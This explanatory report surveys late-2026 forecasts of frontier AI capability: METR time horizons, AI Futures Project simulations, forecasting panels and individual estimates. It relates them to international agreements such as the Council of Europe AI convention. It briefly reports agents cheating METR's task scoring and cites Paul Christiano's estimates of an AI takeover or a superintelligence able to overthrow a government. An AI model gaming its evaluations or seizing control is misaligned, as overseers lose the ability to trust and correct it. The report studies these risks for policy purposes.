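# How forecasts of near-term frontier AI capability shape the urgency of international agreements

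## Capability forecasts and international agreements: the background

A capability forecast is a prediction, ideally with probabilities, of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. In the autumn of 2026, such forecasts were central to a dispute about whether and how quickly states should agree on common rules for the most advanced AI.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development of their own models within a nine-hour period (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both took that position. Industry leaders cited the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves and the possibility of losing control of them (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Ten days after the companies' announcements, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly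 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

How much weight negotiators should give to a forecast depends partly on how it creates urgency for an agreement between states and how uncertain it is. It also depends on whether governments that disagree about the forecast dates still sign an agreement, and what they put in it.

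### What a forecast states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, so a rule for "frontier AI" needs a test of which models count. A US executive order of June 2026 left that test to a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

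A complete forecast specifies a capability, a date and a probability. The arrival date is the date when the capability first exists. Since nobody knows that date, careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. F(t) is the probability that the capability exists by date t. The median forecast is the date m at which F(m) = 0.5, meaning the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely as not to exist by then. The early tail is the value of F at dates well before m.

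A forecast's median and its probability of early arrival both matter. Suppose two forecasters have the same median, 2036, for the same capability, but one puts the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 at 20% and the other at 2%. A newspaper that reports only medians would print the same year for both, but a minister who wants to know whether rules must be in place by 2029 would get very different answers.

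The phrase "AGI by 2030" is imprecise about both the capability and the date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, but the term has no settled definition. One speaker may mean a model that handles most office tasks as well as a competent employee, while another means a system that matches the best scientists. They may also differ on what counts as arrival, since a company can run a system in its own data centre well before the public can buy it, and the system may take years more to change how hospitals or ministries work.

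The word "by" in a forecast such as "AGI by 2030" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the speaker thinks AGI is nearly certain by then, has an even chance, or has a one-in-ten chance that is worth preparing for, and "2030" can mean the first day of the year or the last. Many forecasts also depend on unstated conditions, for example that chip supplies hold up and that no government slows the companies down. Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may therefore expect very different futures, even though someone who says "2040" may expect much the same future as one of them.

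In forecasts, superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. Trump, however, proposed at the General Assembly that "super intelligence" replace the name "artificial intelligence", and he used it that way when addressing Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) describes it as his administration's preferred term for AI. An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean AI products already on sale.

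Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which may speed up progress. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models now produce most of the code at the large AI companies, but could barely write a coherent line four years earlier. Code is only part of AI research, which also includes choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. The statement adds that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would accelerate progress. Forecasters who expect AI to greatly accelerate AI research usually predict a much shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence than those who do not.

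### Forms of agreement, from weakest to strongest

States that want to respond to such forecasts can choose among instruments that differ a good deal in what they oblige anyone to do.

A declaration is the weakest form of international agreement. Governments sign a text that sets out shared aims, without taking on any legal duty. The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, a US-led text on securing supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, is explicitly nonbinding. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. Declarations need not aim at restraint. At the same June summit, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which came out of the November summit in Barbados where Guterres made his request, is an appeal to governments,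 companies and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South.

A dialogue commits governments to keep meeting. The main example is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. A 40-member scientific panel supplies the dialogue with evidence but, by design, makes no policy recommendations. In the written consultations before the session, governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. So far, the mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

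An incident channel, narrower and more practical than a dialogue, is a set of named contacts through whom one government can quickly tell another that, for example, an AI system has broken into outside networks and that nobody ordered the attack. Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed sharing information about incidents in Évian in June 2026. Guterres asked in Bridgetown for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

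Common testing standards go further, because they require the parties to agree on what they are measuring. Without them, two governments can examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is dangerous, and a rule that depends on the result has no agreed basis. Work on such standards is at an early stage. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, has a study group on benchmarking AI and held a workshop on testing in July 2026. At the same summit, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation methods and resources across countries. Guterres's framework could also begin with testing. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

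The most developed testing arrangements are between a government and companies, so they are not international agreements. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The June executive order added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence, and Tanner and colleagues note that it does not directly mention testing.

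The strongest form of international agreement is a binding treaty with verification, in which states accept legal obligations and a way for the others to check that they comply. Nuclear safeguards are the familiar model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let international inspectors examine their nuclear material and sites.

No binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, but Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

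### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel were among the non-European countries that took part in the negotiations.

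The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to adopt measures to identify, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to those values. Parties must also give people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to complain and, where appropriate, require testing before a system's first use. The convention does not limit how capable a model may become or how much computing power a company may use to train it, and several of its clauses leave frontier development largely outside its scope.

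The most important exemption is Article 3(3), which excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use" from the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Frontier companies train and refine their models before anyone outside can use them, so the stage at which new capabilities emerge is mostly exempt. Two modest provisions still apply at that stage. Article 13 calls on parties to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI, and Article 25 has them exchange information about risks, including those found in research.

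The convention's treatment of private companies is another large gap, since they build most frontier models. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each party can choose to apply the convention's principles and obligations or to take "other appropriate measures". Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel had pushed to leave the private sector out altogether, and point out that neither the convention nor its official commentary explains what the other measures might be. Norway has chosen full application, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available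 there or use them there, but this wording does not mention training.

Article 3 also doesn't require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence entirely. These are the fields in which a government would have the most reason to build powerful systems secretly from its rivals.

The convention also gives the parties no joint way to impose a moratorium or ban. Under Article 16(4), each party assesses for itself whether certain uses of AI call for one. The clause concerns only uses, and a state that sees no problem need do nothing. Each party designates its own body to monitor compliance and is not inspected by the others, but it reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The text names no particular sanctions for a government that fails to comply, as Computer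 Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* observed when the first states signed. A party may leave at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later. Tightening the rules is slower, because an amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it.

Even these obligations do not yet bind anyone as treaty law. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification.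 If four more had arrived in mid-December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature.

Neither of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI is a party to the convention. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues report. The United States signed the convention the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. China has not signed, and because it did not take part in the drafting, it could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

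## How near-term AI forecasts are made

Forecasters estimate when AI will reach a given capability by extending a measured trend, simulating AI research, polling a panel or weighing the evidence themselves. Most combine these methods. The best-known simulation takes a measured trend as an input, and several people who publish personal forecasts rely on the same measurements, so forecasts that agree are often less independent than they look.

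### Extending a trend

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a computer can score. To measure the length of each task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

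An AI agent then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and correct them. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

Here T is how long the task takes a person, P(T) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter (a quarter of H if β is 1).

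A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's working day, because METR compares models with capable people who are new to the project, and does so on tidy, well-specified tasks. METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

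To turn such measurements into a forecast, METR plots the horizons of successive frontier models against time and fits an exponential:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that this curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would shoot up to infinity at a finite date. Rearranging gives the wait until a chosen horizon H:

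t = d × log2(H/H0)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12.0 hours. METR first listed the model on 20 February 2026, a convenient starting date for the calculation, and corrected a mistake in its measurements on 3 March. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time, d, of 130.8 days if the trend starts in 2023. Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or 497 days, so the forecast date is early July 2027.

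The same calculation with other doubling times gives quite different dates:

| Doubling time d | Growth per year | 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) | 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 10 times | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 130.8 days | 6.9 times | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 165.3 days | 4.6 times | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| 196.5 days | 3.6 times | March 2028 | February 2030 |

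All four doubling times have some basis. METR gets 196.5 days from the whole record since 2019. Its previous set of tasks gave 165.3 days for the period since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. The figure fell to 130.8 days after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so the choice of tasks affects the measured pace. The 110-day row corresponds to the tenfold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* infers from the most recent models. The same essay predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power.

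An error in the doubling time d matters more the further ahead the target lies. Between the fastest and slowest rows, the date for a month-long task moves by 11 months and the date for a year-long task by 21 months. An error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours, every date would be one doubling time later.

Testing which row is right has become difficult. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level when METR added it in May 2026. For early December 2026, the formula gives a horizon of about 55 hours with the 130.8-day doubling time and 33 hours with the 196.5-day one, but METR can't reliably distinguish the two with its current tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the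 tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. There are also few very long tasks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that the completion times given for people on those tasks are more often guesses.

The formula for such a trend predicts when models will manage tasks of a certain length. To turn that into a date a diplomat could use, a forecaster must also decide what length corresponds to automating AI research, and METR's data don't establish that length.

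### Simulating AI research

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group makes its forecasts with a computer model of how an AI company improves its own systems. One of the model's main milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

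The forecasting model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable AI system with half the computation, its effective compute has doubled. Forecasters enter estimates of how fast computing power and research staff will grow, how much AI helps programmers today, and how capable an Automated Coder must be.

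The simulation then runs in a loop. More effective compute yields AI that can do more of the coding, which speeds up research. Research improves the software, which raises effective compute again. At later stages the model also automates research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The forecasters run the simulation many times, drawing input values from the ranges they consider plausible. The model's F(t) is the share of runs in which the Automated Coder exists by date t.

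In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, listed four reasons:

- The group switched to METR's new set of tasks.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
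- Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The last of these is a judgement about where to set the threshold. Under the simple exponential formula, lowering it from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that accounts for about six months of the shift of roughly a year and a half.

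By August the AI Futures Project thought relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group therefore added two other ways of forecasting when that milestone will be reached. One extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue as models become more capable, and relies on a guess about what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

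The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain over unaided work, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

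Nobody knows the current uplift precisely, though. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's calculation gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

The three methods produced similar dates in August, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

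The forecasters also adjust the simulation's output. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and published 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier because *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put real progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) commented that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions had not converged, even though they share a model and most of their data, one of the forecasters replied that this was somewhat concerning.

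The August update also clarified that the group's dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. If states agreed to slow development and the milestone came later, that would therefore not show that the forecast had been wrong.

The largest revision came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

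The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. They looked mainly at a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The median date for this milestone in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably arrive during 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on its arrival before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call this top-expert-dominating AI, and it roughly matches superintelligence.

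The new dates depend heavily on METR's assessment of one company, and also on how AI gets from automating AI research to outperforming experts in every other field. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that METR's findings bear only on the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think the obstacle comes after that, for example in collecting data from other fields, so METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli at first largely confirmed the findings but grew less comfortable with that position, and now considers computing power for experiments a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

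### Asking a panel

In a forecasting survey, the organisers describe an event and set a date, and each panel member gives a probability that the event will happen by that date. The median is the panel's central estimate, and the spread shows how much the members disagree. Asking the same panel again later shows whether opinion is changing.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts through LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025.

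The wording and timing of the question limit what negotiators can take from this result. LEAP asked how likely AI was to have reached various levels of impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by how much they change the world. The answers are probabilities for a single year, so they don't give an arrival date to compare with Kokotajlo's. They also concern impact, which can trail capability by years. The panel answered half a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led other forecasters to revise their dates.

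Metaculus, a public forecasting site, lets anyone with an account enter a forecast and combines the entries into a running estimate. In its long-running question on general AI, a system qualifies only if it can, among other things, assemble a model car from written instructions. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research in 2028 but thinks robots will lag could therefore enter a date in the 2030s without contradiction.

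### Relying on judgement

Some of the forecasts that drew the most attention in November 2026 came from individuals who argued their case without a formal model. This approach lets them consider evidence that doesn't fit into a data series, but others can't rerun the forecast with different numbers.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Speaking as a private citizen in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

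That is a forecast of what AI could do. Christiano puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). A headline that swaps the two numbers misstates his view by a factor of three. He also stresses that the timing is highly uncertain, as *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) notes.

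Patel had shortened his own forecast a few days before that interview appeared. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

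Patel argues mainly from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, which they can test by experiment. His argument gives a reason to expect research to speed up soon, but it doesn't give a probability for each year.

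Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He spoke with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, a scenario in which AI systems doing research find better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Each improvement produces better AI researchers, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months.

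Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. In the conversation he put it at 10–20% over the next three years, and Patel's summary gives about 20% for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. He expects today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more training data than a person, to disappear once AI does all the research.

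### Medians and early tails

The table brings together forecasts from August and November 2026. They use different milestones, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Milestone | Median | Early tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Over 50% by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before or after the end of 2027, depending on the forecaster | 35–65% before 2028 |
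| Halstead, in the August update of the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2028 (implied) | Somewhat under 50% by the end of 2027 |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Not given | About 33% by November 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | "Plausibly" in 2027, no figure |
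| Kokotajlo, in discussion with Erdil, published by Patel | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in the same discussion published by Patel | Full automation | 2040 | 10–20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's median forecasts are more than a decade apart. They differ less on the probability of an early date, which Erdil puts at up to 20% and Kokotajlo at somewhat over 50%. Patel reports that neither considered this difference huge.

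A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p to a fast route, on which AI research speeds itself up and the milestone arrives before 2029. The rest of the probability falls evenly over the 25 years from the start of 2030. As long as p is below one half, the median is

m = 2030 + 25 × (0.5 − p)/(1 − p)

If the probability of the fast route, p, is 20%, the median falls in mid 2039, close to Erdil's. Doubling p to 40% brings the median forward only to early 2034. Once p passes 50%, the median jumps to before 2029. Two forecasters who agree about the slow route but differ by 35 percentage points on p can therefore publish medians more than ten years apart.

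## How reliable the forecasts are

Enough AI forecasts have come due since 2024 to compare them with events. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast test scores and AI companies' revenue would rise, but several famous predictions that AI would soon replace or outperform people were too early. Forecasters disagree most about when AI will be able to automate AI research, and these results don't settle that question.

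### Graded forecasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and social media posts. Participants had high expectations of AI, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
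|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
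| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The participants predicted most test scores closely but underestimated revenue by almost half. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

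Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. Some people who expect such machines later also expect scores to rise quickly, but think scores are weak evidence of progress towards them. A year of accurate predictions about test scores therefore can't show whose arrival date is right.

Forecasts over a slightly longer period have more clearly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared results with predictions from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Most forecasters had expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies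 passed $100 billion in July. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Todd, a member of the panel, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most expected, but models reached 94% by September. Progress had sped up after 2024, and he attributes his early misses mainly to often placing his forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one.

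Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in the scenario *AI 2027* by estimating how fast each measure had moved relative to the pace the scenario predicted. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of that pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

The grade depends partly on how the graders average. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category. The scenario's score on time horizons is 1.04 against the forecasters' own central projection but 0.66 against the graph they first published, which contained an error.

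By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. A government relying on the February grade would have concluded that it had extra time, but by November the same forecasters thought most of that time was gone.

Several well-known public predictions expected AI to advance sooner than it did. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows, and four had failed. These included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The sample is tiny, and it is bound to overrepresent bold predictions because those with early dates are settled first. Todd finds that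 AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The annual State of AI Report offers a larger sample of predictions, each covering the following 12 months. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Experienced observers who chose their own questions were fully right only about half the time, even a year ahead.

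### The mathematics results of 2026

The largest measured forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. On 20 November 2026, about 28 years before that date, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems and had arguably been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

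The proof was one of many recent AI results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when they resolved at most four in a single year. Counterexamples, which some people thought were AI's main strength, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

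OpenAI released the largest batch on 6 October, publishing results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results are full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. The model failed on most of the problems but solved enough to transform the field. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that one of the theorems had previously seemed "complete science fiction".

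Todd had given a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, and having new ideas. Many forecasters who expect AI to progress slowly in research assume a similar gap, but in mathematics it closed within about a year.

The surprise is weaker evidence about other fields than about mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can generate many attempts and easily discard the bad ones. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete formal proof. Computers can't check drug trials or diplomatic plans this way. The results also had no immediate economic effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications, although he expected people who understood the new ideas to find uses for them eventually.

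### Common sources of error

Tests of AI can differ greatly from real work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a trial in which staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

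RE-Bench had shown a similar gap a year earlier. A score of 1.13 is above the human experts' baseline, but companies that reached it still needed human researchers. The benchmark has seven tidy tasks that give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many experiments at once.

Models can also score well on average and still be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions from *Humanity's First Exam* that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86%. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower.

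Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and a single mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds only 54% of the time (0.97^20). An AI that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better. A forecaster who assumes a model that scores 97% on a test is dependable enough to run a public service could still be years too early.

Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that the supply of computing power will keep growing at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate to mid-2026 would have overestimated quarterly sales by a factor of about nine.

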